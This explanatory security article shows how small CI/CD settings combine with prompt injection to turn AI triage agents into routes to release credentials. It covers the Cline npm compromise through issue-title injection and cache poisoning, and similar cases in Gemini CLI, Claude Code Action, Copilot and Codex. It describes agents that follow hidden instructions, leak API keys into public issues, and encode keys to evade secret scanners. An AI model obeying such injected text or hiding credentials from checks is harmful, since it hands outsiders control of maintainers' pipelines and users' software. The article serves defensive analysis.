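# How small CI/CD misconfigurations combine into attack paths for AI agents, and how to find excess permissions first

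## What can an AI agent reach inside a build and release pipeline?

A continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline is the automated system that builds, tests and releases software when its code or project page changes. It needs a lot of authority because it has to fetch the source code, run it and publish the result under the project's name, usually with nobody watching. GitHub, which hosts code and runs pipelines for it, describes CI/CD tools as offering "remote code execution as a service" and warns that this makes them attractive to attackers.

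Until recently, a pipeline ran only commands that its maintainers had written in advance. Many now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a command line. Teams use them to triage issues (sort and label incoming bug reports), review code and help prepare releases. The large AI companies supply ready-made components for this. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GitHub code search returned about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

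These are counts of files, not of exposed projects, because one project can hold several such files and many of the files may let only trusted staff start the agent. Using a different search, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 agent workflows from 10,792 repositories (a repository stores a project's code and its history), or about five files for every four repositories. The numbers will probably grow, because GitHub made its own tool for agent workflows, GitHub Agentic Workflows, generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Maintainers describe the task in plain English, and the tool compiles the description into an ordinary workflow file.

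What an agent can reach depends more on the settings around it than on its model. These settings are easiest to see in one ordinary run.

### A stranger opens an issue

Suppose a project's maintainers want an agent to label new issues, which are posts on the project's page. On a public project, almost anyone with an account can write one. The maintainers add a workflow, a file that sets which jobs the pipeline runs, which events trigger them, and which permissions they have. When a stranger posts a bug report, GitHub registers the new issue as an event and starts the workflow's job.

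When an issue event triggers a workflow, GitHub uses the workflow file from the default branch, the project's main line of code, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. A stranger who opens an issue therefore cannot rewrite the job and can only supply text.

Outsiders who propose code changes face stricter rules than outsiders who post issues. They usually submit a change as a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository. When that pull request starts an ordinary run, GitHub withholds the project's secrets and makes the job's token read-only, and a maintainer may have to approve the run if the contributor is new. GitHub lists no such limits for issues, so a maintainer who knows about the limits on pull requests from forks may wrongly assume that they apply to issues too.

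The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit security group, says that a workflow triggered by a comment can hold a write token and secrets, and can bypass the approval step for pull requests. The `pull_request_target` trigger can also give a workflow broad access, because it responds to outsiders' pull requests but runs in the context of the main project. GitHub warns against using it to build or run the outsider's code.

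Some agent actions (GitHub's term for reusable components that a workflow can run as steps) add a second check on who caused the event before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Security* notes of November 2025, only users with write access to the repository can trigger the Claude Code Action, unless the maintainers lift this limit with the `allowed_non_write_users` setting. Anthropic marks the setting as risky and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as issue labelling. The labelling project's maintainers lift the limit because the issues that need sorting come from strangers. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, a rule for checking workflow files, rates the setting as high severity when it allows any user, and uses this kind of triage workflow as its example.

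Many actions may not check who is calling them. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions from GitHub's AI-assisted category and related searches, and found an explicit control on the caller's identity in 21. Only 160 of the 1,033 contained a true agent and 301 used no language model, so the raw figure exaggerates the gap. Even if all 21 were agents, about seven in eight agents would lack the control. The analysis relied on each action's published interface, so it could miss a check in the code.

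GitHub (2026) opened a public preview in June of rules that let administrators control which people and events can start workflows across an organisation. With these rules, a misconfigured workflow file no longer determines on its own what can trigger it.

Once a job passes these gates, it gets a runner, the machine that executes its steps. GitHub-hosted runners are clean, temporary virtual machines, so nothing the agent leaves on the disk survives the job. Self-hosted runners, which a team supplies itself, don't come with that guarantee, and GitHub advises almost never using them for public repositories.

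### What the job holds

At the start of each job, GitHub creates a credential called the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which the workflow can use to act on the repository. According to GitHub, the token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. The `permissions` key in the workflow file sets what the token can do, with separate entries for areas such as code (`contents`), issues, pull requests and packages. The labeller needs write access to issues, but if its token also had write access to contents, it could change the project's code.

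If the file has no such key, the token takes its permissions from a default in the repository's or organisation's settings. When GitHub (2021) introduced these controls, it let administrators set the default to either read and write access to everything or read access to repository contents, and kept the broader option as the initial setting. GitHub now recommends the narrower one. An older project may still have the broad default, so a newly added agent would get a token with write access that nobody chose to give it.

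Leaving the token out of the agent's inputs does not help. GitHub notes that an action can read the token from the job's context even if the workflow never passes it along, so the token's permissions are what matter. GitHub prevents most events caused by the token from starting another workflow. This rule exists to prevent endless loops, but it also closes some routes from one workflow to another. The exceptions are `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which exist to start workflows on request. Pull requests that the token opens or updates can also start runs, but those runs wait for a person's approval.

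Secrets are stored credentials, such as a publishing token or an API key, that the pipeline can pass to a job. An agent job commonly needs at least one, the key for its language model. OWASP recommends giving a secret only to the step that needs it instead of the whole job. GitHub also lets a project keep its most valuable secrets in a protected environment, which a job can use only after a designated reviewer approves.

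Secrets are usually scoped more loosely. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its March security roadmap that it scopes them to whole repositories or organisations, and that credentials "flow broadly by default" when one workflow reuses another. It planned controls that would tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow. The standard step that copies the repository onto the runner also keeps a Git credential there for later steps, unless the maintainers set `persist-credentials` to false.

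### What the agent can do with it

Wang and colleagues separate actions that only return text from agentic ones that can edit files, run shell commands, post comments or call GitHub's APIs. An agent whose only tool applies labels can, at worst, apply the wrong label. An agent with an unrestricted shell can do nearly anything that a program on the runner can do, which may include reading files and environment variables that contain credentials. Some actions run the shell in a sandbox, and Isbarov and colleagues found that such details decided whether an attack worked, so an agent with a shell may still be unable to read the secrets.

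An agent can send what it reads elsewhere if the network allows it. GitHub stated in its March roadmap that its hosted runners allow unrestricted outbound access and that it aimed to preview a firewall for them within six to nine months. OWASP suggests third-party tools for restricting the traffic. In October, GitHub (2026) previewed a narrower firewall that inspects package downloads by runners and coding agents if someone configures those machines to use it. Even with a complete network block, an agent that can comment on a public issue can still publish text there.

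A job can also affect other workflows through what it leaves behind, for instance in a shared file cache or on a self-hosted runner that several repositories use. Within one workflow, the agent's answer can affect later jobs. Wang and colleagues describe a simplified version of a case from OpenAI's own Codex repository. One job gave the agent an issue's title and text and asked it to choose labels, and a second job used a script to apply them. An outsider who influenced the agent's answer could therefore influence the second job without sending it any input directly.

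Most of these settings sit a few lines apart in one file, and they have to be read together. An example workflow from StepSecurity, a pipeline-security company, can start the agent when an issue mentions @claude. The token can only read code, issues and pull requests, but the job also receives an Anthropic API key and lets the agent use the Bash shell tool. The job can also request a signed statement of its identity, which is the basis of federated login to cloud accounts. The network monitor is in audit mode, so it records outbound connections without blocking them. Whether the job is safe depends on Anthropic's check of who wrote the mention and on what any cloud account would grant to that identity, and checking only the token's access to the repository would miss both.

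### Why an agent differs from a fixed script

The agent has no separate, smaller set of permissions. It acts with the job's token, secrets and machine, or, as Wang and colleagues put it, "under the workflow's authority". A fixed script has the same authority but handles the stranger's text differently.

A labelling script might search each issue for the word "crash" and add the label "bug" when it finds it. Whatever a stranger writes in the issue, the script only checks for that word. Scripts are still open to injection when a workflow pastes an issue title straight into a command, because the shell can parse part of the title as code. GitHub documents a good remedy, which is to put the title in a variable first so that it isn't used to generate the script. Nobody has an equally clean remedy for agents. An agent has to interpret the stranger's text to decide what to do, so instructions in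 that text can change what it does.

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as instructions. For example, an issue might report that a button overlaps a menu, then ask whoever sorts the issues to label this one "birthday" and reply with a poem about ducks. A human volunteer would ignore the request and label the issue a display bug. An agent that writes the poem has taken an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. This does no harm here because the agent can only label and comment. If it also had a shell and a token with more permissions, the same mistake would let whoever wrote the issue use both.

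Isbarov and colleagues note that leading models increasingly resist instructions in issue and pull-request text, but for every provider they tested, they found at least one high-severity attack that worked in the configurations they ran. Better resistance makes an agent less likely to follow such instructions, but a maintainer cannot treat it as a substitute for restricting the agent's permissions.

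A developer working alongside an agent can often catch its mistakes. Anthropic describes a manual mode in which Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs any command outside a built-in read-only set. In an unattended pipeline run, nobody is there to approve the agent's actions, so the maintainers have to decide in advance what it may do and set that in the workflow file.

### When settings combine

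A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program, which its developers fix in a new version. A misconfiguration is a setting that grants more access than intended, without any flaw in the software. For example, the `allowed_non_write_users` setting does what Anthropic documented. If a maintainer uses it in the wrong workflow, no patch will fix the mistake, and a tool that looks for outdated versions won't detect it. The distinction is less clear when settings combine. Wang and colleagues write that an action's capabilities and inputs are "not vulnerabilities by themselves", but they use the word for workflows that combine them with strangers' text in an exploitable way.

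Excess permission is access that an agent or workflow holds but does not need for its task. The labeller needs to read issues, apply labels and reach its model. A publishing key or permission to change code would be excess. The labeller would produce the same labels with or without that extra access, so people are unlikely to notice it in daily use.

An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each giving the access the next one needs. In the labelling project, an open trigger would bring the stranger's text to the agent, an unrestricted shell would let a misled agent read a credential on the runner, and the open network would let it send the credential out. Different people may have chosen these settings in different years, each for a decent reason. Restricting any one of them would break this chain, but if only the network were closed, the agent might still be able to send the credential out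 in a comment.

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows to interrupt such chains by default. According to GitHub's *Permissions* documentation, the agent's job runs read-only, and separate jobs perform the writes using sanitised content, so the job that reads the stranger's issue has no write token. Maintainers can still undo this separation. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a workflow grants directly.

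## How did a GitHub issue title lead to Cline's release credentials?

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that developers install as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort and answer new issues, much like the labeller described above but with more tools. On 17 February 2026, someone used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release an altered version of the CLI.

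In between, the security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how a stranger could use an issue title to obtain that token (*Clinejection*, 2026). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms the settings the route depended on. Neither account establishes that the intruder used this route.

### What the triage job could do

Cline's maintainers set `allowed_non_write_users` to a wildcard, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could read, write and search files, fetch web pages, and run Bash commands.

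On paper, Cline's workflow came close to the extremely limited permissions that Anthropic advises for this setting. Its token could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. The only secret in the job was the Anthropic API key.

Khan tested the workflow on his own copy of the repository by hiding instructions in an issue title. In every attempt, Claude followed them and used the shell to install a software package. The package ran its own script during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. Cline later wrote that giving a shell to an agent that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

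Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) sensibly recommends never placing issue titles directly in a prompt. That would not have been enough here, because the attacker could have put the same instructions in the issue body. Removing the agent's shell access would have done more to prevent the attack.

### How the cache connected triage to releases

Most builds need a lot of third-party code that rarely changes. GitHub's cache keeps a copy so later runs don't have to download it again. Each cache entry has a key, often computed from the file that lists the project's dependencies. When a workflow looks up a matching key, GitHub restores the stored files.

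According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, a workflow run can restore cache entries from its own branch or the default branch, but not from a sibling branch. Entries created by a pull request's run are available only to that pull request. Workflows triggered by issues run on the default branch, as did Cline's nightly release workflow. Cline's issue triage workflow therefore shared a cache with the release workflow, although triage did not need the cache.

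The read-only token did not prevent this because access to the cache depends on a second credential. GitHub explained in a community post that every run receives this credential automatically, whatever the `permissions` block contains. A job can therefore write to the cache even if a maintainer removes every permission from its workflow token. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, includes an example of a vulnerable job with empty permissions.

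Cache poisoning means planting files in a cache so that a more trusted workflow later restores and runs them. Nobody can change an existing cache entry, and Cline's triage token lacked the permission to delete one. But GitHub itself deletes the least recently used entries when a repository exceeds its cache limit, which is 10 GB by default (GitHub, 2025). An outsider who controlled the triage job could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries, and save their own files under the same keys.

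How long this took depended on how often GitHub cleared the cache. GitHub had been clearing it every 24 hours, but *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that checks would become hourly in November. Khan and Cline both describe the new eviction as immediate, and Khan wrote that the whole operation could take minutes within a single run. Even with hourly checks, an attacker would no longer have had to wait for a daily clean-up. GitHub made the change to manage storage, a month before Cline added its agent.

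GitHub has since blocked this step of the attack. On 26 June 2026, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* that a run gets read-only cache access if someone other than a collaborator can trigger it and it uses the default branch's cache. Cline's triage workflow met both conditions. Runs started by a push or a schedule can still write to the shared cache, so harmful code that enters one of them, for example through a compromised dependency, can still reach a release workflow that restores from that cache. OWASP recommends disabling all caching in release workflows.

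At about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline's nightly workflow restored a folder of third-party code from a cache, installed the publishing tools and released a test version of the extension. The job had access to the publishing tokens, so anyone who had planted files in that folder could have run code in the same job.

### Nightly tokens with production access

The production release workflow did not restore the cache, and Cline told Khan that it also required a maintainer's approval. These safeguards did not protect production releases because the nightly tokens could publish them too.

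The tokens in Cline's nightly release workflow could also publish production releases. Cline distributes its extension through two stores, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. Both tie a publishing token to the publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline used one publisher identity for its nightly and production extensions. It distributes the CLI through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline's nightly and production versions were the same package, so that limit would not have blocked production releases.

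The approval step was also weak because it controlled only the workflow. Anyone with a publishing token could skip the workflow and publish straight to the registry from their own computer.

npm offers a way to prevent that, called trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a signed statement of a workflow's identity in place of a stored token. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, compared the altered package with a nightly release and found that Cline had set up trusted publishing but had apparently not switched off publishing by token. The sources disagree about how long Cline had been using it. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, wrote that all earlier legitimate releases came through trusted publishing, while Cline lists publishing without long-lived tokens among the changes it made after the incident. Either way, npm still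 accepted the old token on 17 February.

| Setting | Why it looked minor alone | What it enabled next | Change that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the triage agent | Issues that need sorting come from strangers | A stranger's text reached the agent | Let only trusted users start the agent |
| The issue title went into the prompt | An agent has to read an issue to sort it | Instructions in the title could steer the agent | No dependable one while the agent reads strangers' text |
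| The agent had a shell | The machine was temporary and the token could not push code | An outsider's code could run in the job | Allow only file reads and the few issue commands needed |
| The triage job could write to the default branch's cache | The cache exists to save time, and triage did not use it | Planted files could reach other workflows | Read-only cache access for runs that outsiders can start |
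| The nightly release restored that cache while holding publishing tokens | It saved a few minutes, and no outsider could start the workflow | Planted files could run beside the tokens | No caching in workflows that publish |
| Nightly tokens could publish production releases | The production workflow had its own approval step | A token from a test build could ship an update to every user | A separate package and publisher identity for nightly releases |
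| npm still accepted a long-lived token | Trusted publishing was already in place | The holder could publish from outside the pipeline | Switch off publishing by token |

These changes would have given different levels of protection. Removing the shell would have stopped the attack before it reached the cache. Separate identities for nightly builds would still have left people who install those builds exposed. Switching off npm tokens would have protected the CLI but not the two extension stores.

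### Why rating each setting separately understates the danger

People who rate findings one at a time usually assume that every other setting works as intended, but in Cline's case the other settings failed too. Under that assumption, it is fair to say that the open trigger only gives an outsider a chance to have a bot read their text, and that the shell adds control of a temporary machine and the theft of an API key. It is also fair to say that the cached nightly build involves no outsider, and that the broad publishing tokens matter only once somebody has stolen them.

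Adding up the separate scores would not fix this, because the danger a bad setting adds depends on the other settings. Khan's route reaches the tokens for an extension that Cline said people had installed five million times because the triage job can write to the cache. Without that permission, the route would end at an API key and some unwanted edits to issues.

A severity rating for the wildcard setting alone is of little use to a maintainer, because the risk depends on what the agent can do. The rule from sisaku-security rates the setting as high severity, while a proposed fix to the code of Anthropic's action labelled it low. The setting is nearly harmless if the agent can only apply labels, but in Cline's case it was the entry point to the release credentials.

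Specialists have made the same misjudgement. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) describes building a tool to find workflows that run outsiders' code. At first, he counted a result as a false positive if the job had a read-only token and no secrets. He then showed that an attacker could use such a job to poison the cache and reach the deployment secrets for the website of Angular, Google's web framework. He also reported to GitHub that the cache credential stayed valid for six hours, even after the job had ended. GitHub replied that this was not a significant security risk, since an attacker would already need to have compromised the credential. It later stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they finish.

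Khan found another route into Angular in December 2025. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how the route began with "no-impact code execution" in a less important repository. He had to convince Google that the full chain was viable.

But if every setting got the score of the worst chain it might join, nearly everything would be critical and a team wouldn't know what to fix first. Plenty of projects use caching in their release workflows without letting strangers run shell commands on the same branch. Khan's examples are also a selected sample, because he writes about cases where the chain worked.

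The objection is a good reason not to raise every score, but teams can still score combinations that actually exist. GitHub's CodeQL rule for cache poisoning does this on a small scale. It flags places where outsiders' text can become code in a job on the default branch, and rates their severity 7.5 out of 10 even if the job has no permissions. For a chain as long as Cline's, a team would need to trace the connections across several workflows and registries, which is the purpose of attack-path maps.

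### From an unanswered report to an altered package

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report.

Cline then removed the triage workflows within 30 minutes. It also removed caching from its publishing workflows and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores without trouble, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team checked npm's organisation-level page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

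On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline, and he forwarded the information to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all earlier tokens. After the incident, it told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully. Cline now tests whether the credential itself still works, a check that belongs in any routine for closing attack paths.

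At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of the CLI, 2.3.0. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and, according to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), deprecated the altered one at 11:30. The altered package was therefore live for about eight hours. Likhith put downloads at roughly 4,000.

StepSecurity's monitoring had flagged the release after 14 minutes. An ordinary user account, not the pipeline, had published the package, and the release lacked the signed record that links a package to its source code and build.

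The intruder had added a single instruction, which installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Cline found that the CLI program itself was identical to the previous release. Likhith described OpenClaw as dangerous to install silently, because its background service can run commands and keeps running after a restart. Plate pointed out that the altered package neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's reading of the immediate harm fits the package better. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some of the downloads did lead to installations.

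The official advisory rates the incident as low severity. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". The rating is defensible for what version 2.3.0 did to the people who installed it, but it is far too low for what the token allowed, because the same person could have published malware to the same users.

### What is known about the intruder

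Khan and Cline agree about the cache, the nightly workflow, the ignored report and the failed revocation, and differ mainly in emphasis. Khan wrote about what an attacker could have done to millions of users through all three distribution channels, while Cline wrote about the one altered npm package that reached them, which had a benign addition. Cline's post-mortem calls the npm token "exposed" and explains how an attacker "could" have obtained it, but does not describe when or how anyone did.

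In its audit, Cline compared the releases from the exposure period with its source code and build records, and found no unauthorised version apart from 2.3.0. It also found no unauthorised commits, which suggests that the token's read-only restriction worked as intended. But checking releases cannot detect a token that someone copied and never used, so the audit does not rule out that the extension-store tokens were stolen before Cline replaced them on 9 February.

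Khan demonstrated only the first part of the chain, in which an issue title makes the agent run an outsider's code. He tested this on the mirror with his own API key and a small change to turn on detailed logging. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stressed that he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's repository. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's workflow files and his success with the same cache technique elsewhere. That makes the route very credible, though he does not report running it from end to end on the mirror.

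Cline's logs add evidence that somebody got further. In several failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, the clean-up step of the action that copies the code onto the runner had failed without producing any output, which was unusual. Khan recognised this as a trace of a cache-poisoning tool he had published, and concluded that someone appeared to have poisoned Cline's cache. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the person had used it.

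Bargury found a likely candidate in public records of GitHub activity. On 28 January, 12 days before Khan published, an unknown account opened an issue on Cline's repository with instructions to the agent in its title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan confirmed that his test mirror had been public until recently, and Bargury concluded that the account's owner had probably copied the technique from there. If so, the technique had leaked while Khan was keeping quiet and waiting for Cline to reply.

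Bargury's published report states with high confidence that this person stole the credentials and later published the altered package. But the working record on Bargury's site, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rates only one of two related claims as high confidence, that the account opened the issue. It rates the claim that the account published the package as low confidence, with the note "No direct evidence". An earlier draft in the same record gave medium confidence to the claim that Khan ran the account. Khan denied this.

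The dates fit together well. The issue appeared on 28 January, the strange failures began three days later, and by 10 February someone was claiming to have working credentials. Khan says only that the publication was "presumably" linked to the flaw he found. None of these accounts includes a log of the npm token leaving Cline's pipeline, so the thief could have been someone else or could have obtained the token another way.

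## How have other coding-agent workflows let outsiders reach stronger credentials?

Cline's maintainers let strangers use an agent with a shell, and the companies that make coding agents ran similar workflows on their own projects. Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers published routes from a public issue to valuable credentials in repositories belonging to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some routes depended on settings that a maintainer had chosen, and others on flaws in the vendor's code. In several, the first credential an attacker could reach was weak, and they would have used it only to get a stronger one.

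*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for Aikido Security, described a triage workflow in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. The workflow stored each issue's title and text in environment variables (named values that a program can read while it runs) before adding them to the prompt. This protects a script from injection, but it doesn't protect an agent, because the agent still reads the text.

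Google had limited the agent to four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on issues. These were enough to leak secrets, because the agent could also read a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and the workflow token, and could write them into a public issue. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, though only some of the workflows Aikido found had a confirmed route to exploitation.

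### How a triage token could start a stronger workflow

Four months later, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found a longer attack path in the same repository. Lisichkin (2026) recounts in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that an automated scanner first flagged Google's triage workflow in another project, google/draco. He opened an issue there with hidden instructions, and the live agent copied the job's environment variables, including a Gemini API key, into the public issue. Pillar blanked the issue and reported the problem on 16 April 2026.

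In Gemini CLI's own triage workflow, Google's developers took the extra precaution of blanking the workflow token in the environment of the agent's step, with a comment explaining that the step ran on untrusted input. But they left `persist-credentials` on, so an earlier step saved the token in a Git settings file. The agent could read that file like any other file in the project.

The limits on the agent's commands did not work either. The workflow ran Gemini CLI in `--yolo` mode, which approves every tool call without asking a person. In versions at the time, this mode also ignored any detailed list of permitted commands, so the agent had an unrestricted shell.

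The triage token had read-only access to the project's code, but its `actions: write` permission let its holder use `workflow_dispatch` to start other workflows in the same repository.

One workflow that the triage token could start was `smoke-test.yml`, a test workflow whose own token could write to the repository's code. Whoever started it could choose which version of the code to test, so an attacker with the triage token could choose a version from their own fork. The attacker's code would then run in a job with the stronger token and could send that token to the attacker, who could then push changes to the project's main branch.

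The triage token would expire when its job ended, so Lisichkin's instructions also made the job wait five minutes. Short-lived credentials leave less time for theft, but five minutes is enough for a program already set up to start a specific workflow.

Lisichkin copied both workflows into Pillar's own organisation and ran the full route there, from the issue to a push to the main branch. His only change was to relax the agent's standing instructions so that it would comply. He argued that such instructions are not a dependable security boundary. Relaxing them is fair when testing permissions, but the demonstration does not show how often Gemini would have complied under Google's original instructions. The test on draco suggests it sometimes would have.

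Google disabled the triage workflow across several repositories on 17 April, the day after the first report. Lisichkin submitted the full chain on 20 April. On 24 April, Google released versions of Gemini CLI that enforce the command list even in `--yolo` mode. It also published an advisory, listed in OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), with the maximum severity of 10.0. The advisory also credits Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found that Gemini CLI automatically trusted configuration files in the folder it was working in.

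The fix did not reach every workflow. Gemini CLI had renamed the setting that holds the command list, but Google's triage workflow still used the old name, `coreTools`. The program ignored the old name and allowed every tool by default, so the strict list a maintainer would have seen in the workflow file had no effect.

*A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Lisichkin discovered this by accident. Assuming that the April fix worked, he first tried to steal a credential using only the two tools on the list, which read files and printed text. The agent printed about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long before it lost track. Then his testing software had the agent run Python, which the list should have blocked. The failed attempt suggests that a short list of tools can make theft much harder when the program enforces it, although Daelman's case shows that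 adding issue edits to the list can undo much of that benefit. Lisichkin reported the problem on 11 June, and Google made the main fixes by 17 June. This time, the exposed credential gave access to a Google Cloud project.

### A flaw and a risky example in the Claude Code Action

Anthropic's Claude Code Action checks who caused an event before it starts the agent. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the check accepted every GitHub App, a kind of program that acts on GitHub under its own identity. An app can open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it, so an outsider could create an app and use it to start the agent.

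One of the action's two modes also checked that a person had caused the event, but the mode for automated tasks lacked this check. The flaw was in the action itself, so a project using that mode could have been exposed even if its maintainers had left the restriction on strangers in place. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January.

A job that uses the action can often request a signed statement of its identity, which Anthropic's server exchanges for a token belonging to the Claude GitHub App. That token can write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. If an agent leaked the job's credentials for requesting this statement, an outsider could gain write access to the code, even if the workflow file limited the job's own token to read access. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered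 the code that other projects download.

RyotaK also reported a problem that did not depend on this flaw. Anthropic's official example triage workflow set `allowed_non_write_users` to a wildcard, as Cline's did. Anthropic's documentation allowed this setting for a narrow use, an issue labeller with write access only to issues, but RyotaK argued that even this was unsafe. A token with that access can edit or delete other people's issues, and the job also has to hold an Anthropic API key. The action also published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, which could expose secrets.

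A token limited to issues could also lead to full write access in a project that ran both a triage agent and the action's default workflow, which responds when a trusted user mentions @claude. An attacker would first open an issue that tricked the triage agent into printing its workflow token in the public summary. They would then wait for a trusted user to open an issue mentioning @claude, and use the token to edit that issue before the default workflow's agent read it. The action checked who had created the issue, so it would treat the altered text as the trusted user's. The agent could then leak what the attacker needed to obtain the Claude App's token.

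This attack works only if the edit lands after the workflow starts and before the agent fetches the issue, and if the triage token is still valid at that point. Anthropic has since made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. It also turned off the public summary by default and removed credentials from the environment of programs that the agent launches. Anthropic revised these fixes several times between February and April as researchers found ways around them.

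Microsoft (2026) described another gap on 5 June. When strangers could start the agent, Anthropic ran the agent's Bash tool in a sandbox without the job's secrets, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main program. Microsoft's researchers opened a test workflow to strangers and got the agent to read the main program's environment, which contained the Anthropic API key. They disguised the request as a compliance review and had the agent alter the key so that GitHub's secret scanner would not recognise it.

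Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April, and Anthropic closed it on 5 May by blocking access to sensitive system files. Outsiders could exploit the gap only if the maintainers had opened the workflow to them, but those maintainers had good reason to think the sandbox protected their secrets.

Microsoft began this research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one repository, a fork of a documentation project, someone persuaded an agent to open a pull request containing code that could steal visitors' session tokens. Microsoft believed the person was using the fork to test techniques.

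### Agents with more protection

Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, got past all three protections that GitHub had added to its Copilot agent, so these extra layers did not solve the problem. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account of attacks on three agents. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct compromised machines. In these attacks, GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attacker needs no outside server.

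Copilot removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's shell, but the shell could inspect other programs on the same machine that still had them. GitHub scanned the agent's changes for secrets, but encoding the credentials hid their usual patterns. A firewall limited outgoing connections, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent could publish the encoded credentials in a pull request. The attack required someone with access to the project to assign the issue to Copilot. That person would see only a harmless request, because the attacker's instructions were in a comment that GitHub hides when it displays an issue.

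The other two attacks were simpler. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, a separate action that checks pull requests, put the pull request's title in the prompt and set no limits on the agent's tools. The agent posted an API key and a workflow token in its review as a "security finding". An outsider could attack this action only in projects that gave pull requests from forks access to secrets, for example through `pull_request_target`. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own API key in a public comment.

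OpenAI's Codex repository had an issue labeller that ran its agent in a sandbox. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe using an issue to run code inside the sandbox. They escaped through a debugging channel, read secrets from another program's memory, and used cache poisoning to gain control of the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm. The attack-path product made by their company, Depi, had flagged the possible prompt injection, but Depi's customers had assumed the finding was a false positive.

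An agent can also cause harm without leaking a credential. In *GitLost* (Noma Security, July 2026), Levi tested a GitHub Agentic Workflow that could read every repository in an organisation, including private ones. An issue in a public repository caused the agent to post a private repository's README file as a public comment. GitHub's separation of reading from writing did not prevent this, because the agent was allowed to read the file and the workflow was supposed to post its answer. Someone must have given the agent wider access than a workflow token provides.

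### Who was responsible?

The causes differ enough that no single party is to blame for all these cases. The table covers the cases where the researchers described both the settings and the vendor's response.

| Case | Entry point | What opened the route | Credential exposed | Was the default safe? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, December 2025 | Issue title or text | Setting: the agent could edit public issues and read secrets | Gemini key, cloud token and workflow token | No, in Google's own workflow | Fixed the workflow within four days |
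| Gemini CLI, April 2026 | Issue text | Both: a token with broad permissions, and a mode that ignored the command list | Triage token, then a token that could write code | No | Disabled the workflow, then enforced the list |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Design: no limits on tools | Anthropic key and workflow token | Mostly, because GitHub withholds secrets from forks | Blocked one command and added warnings |
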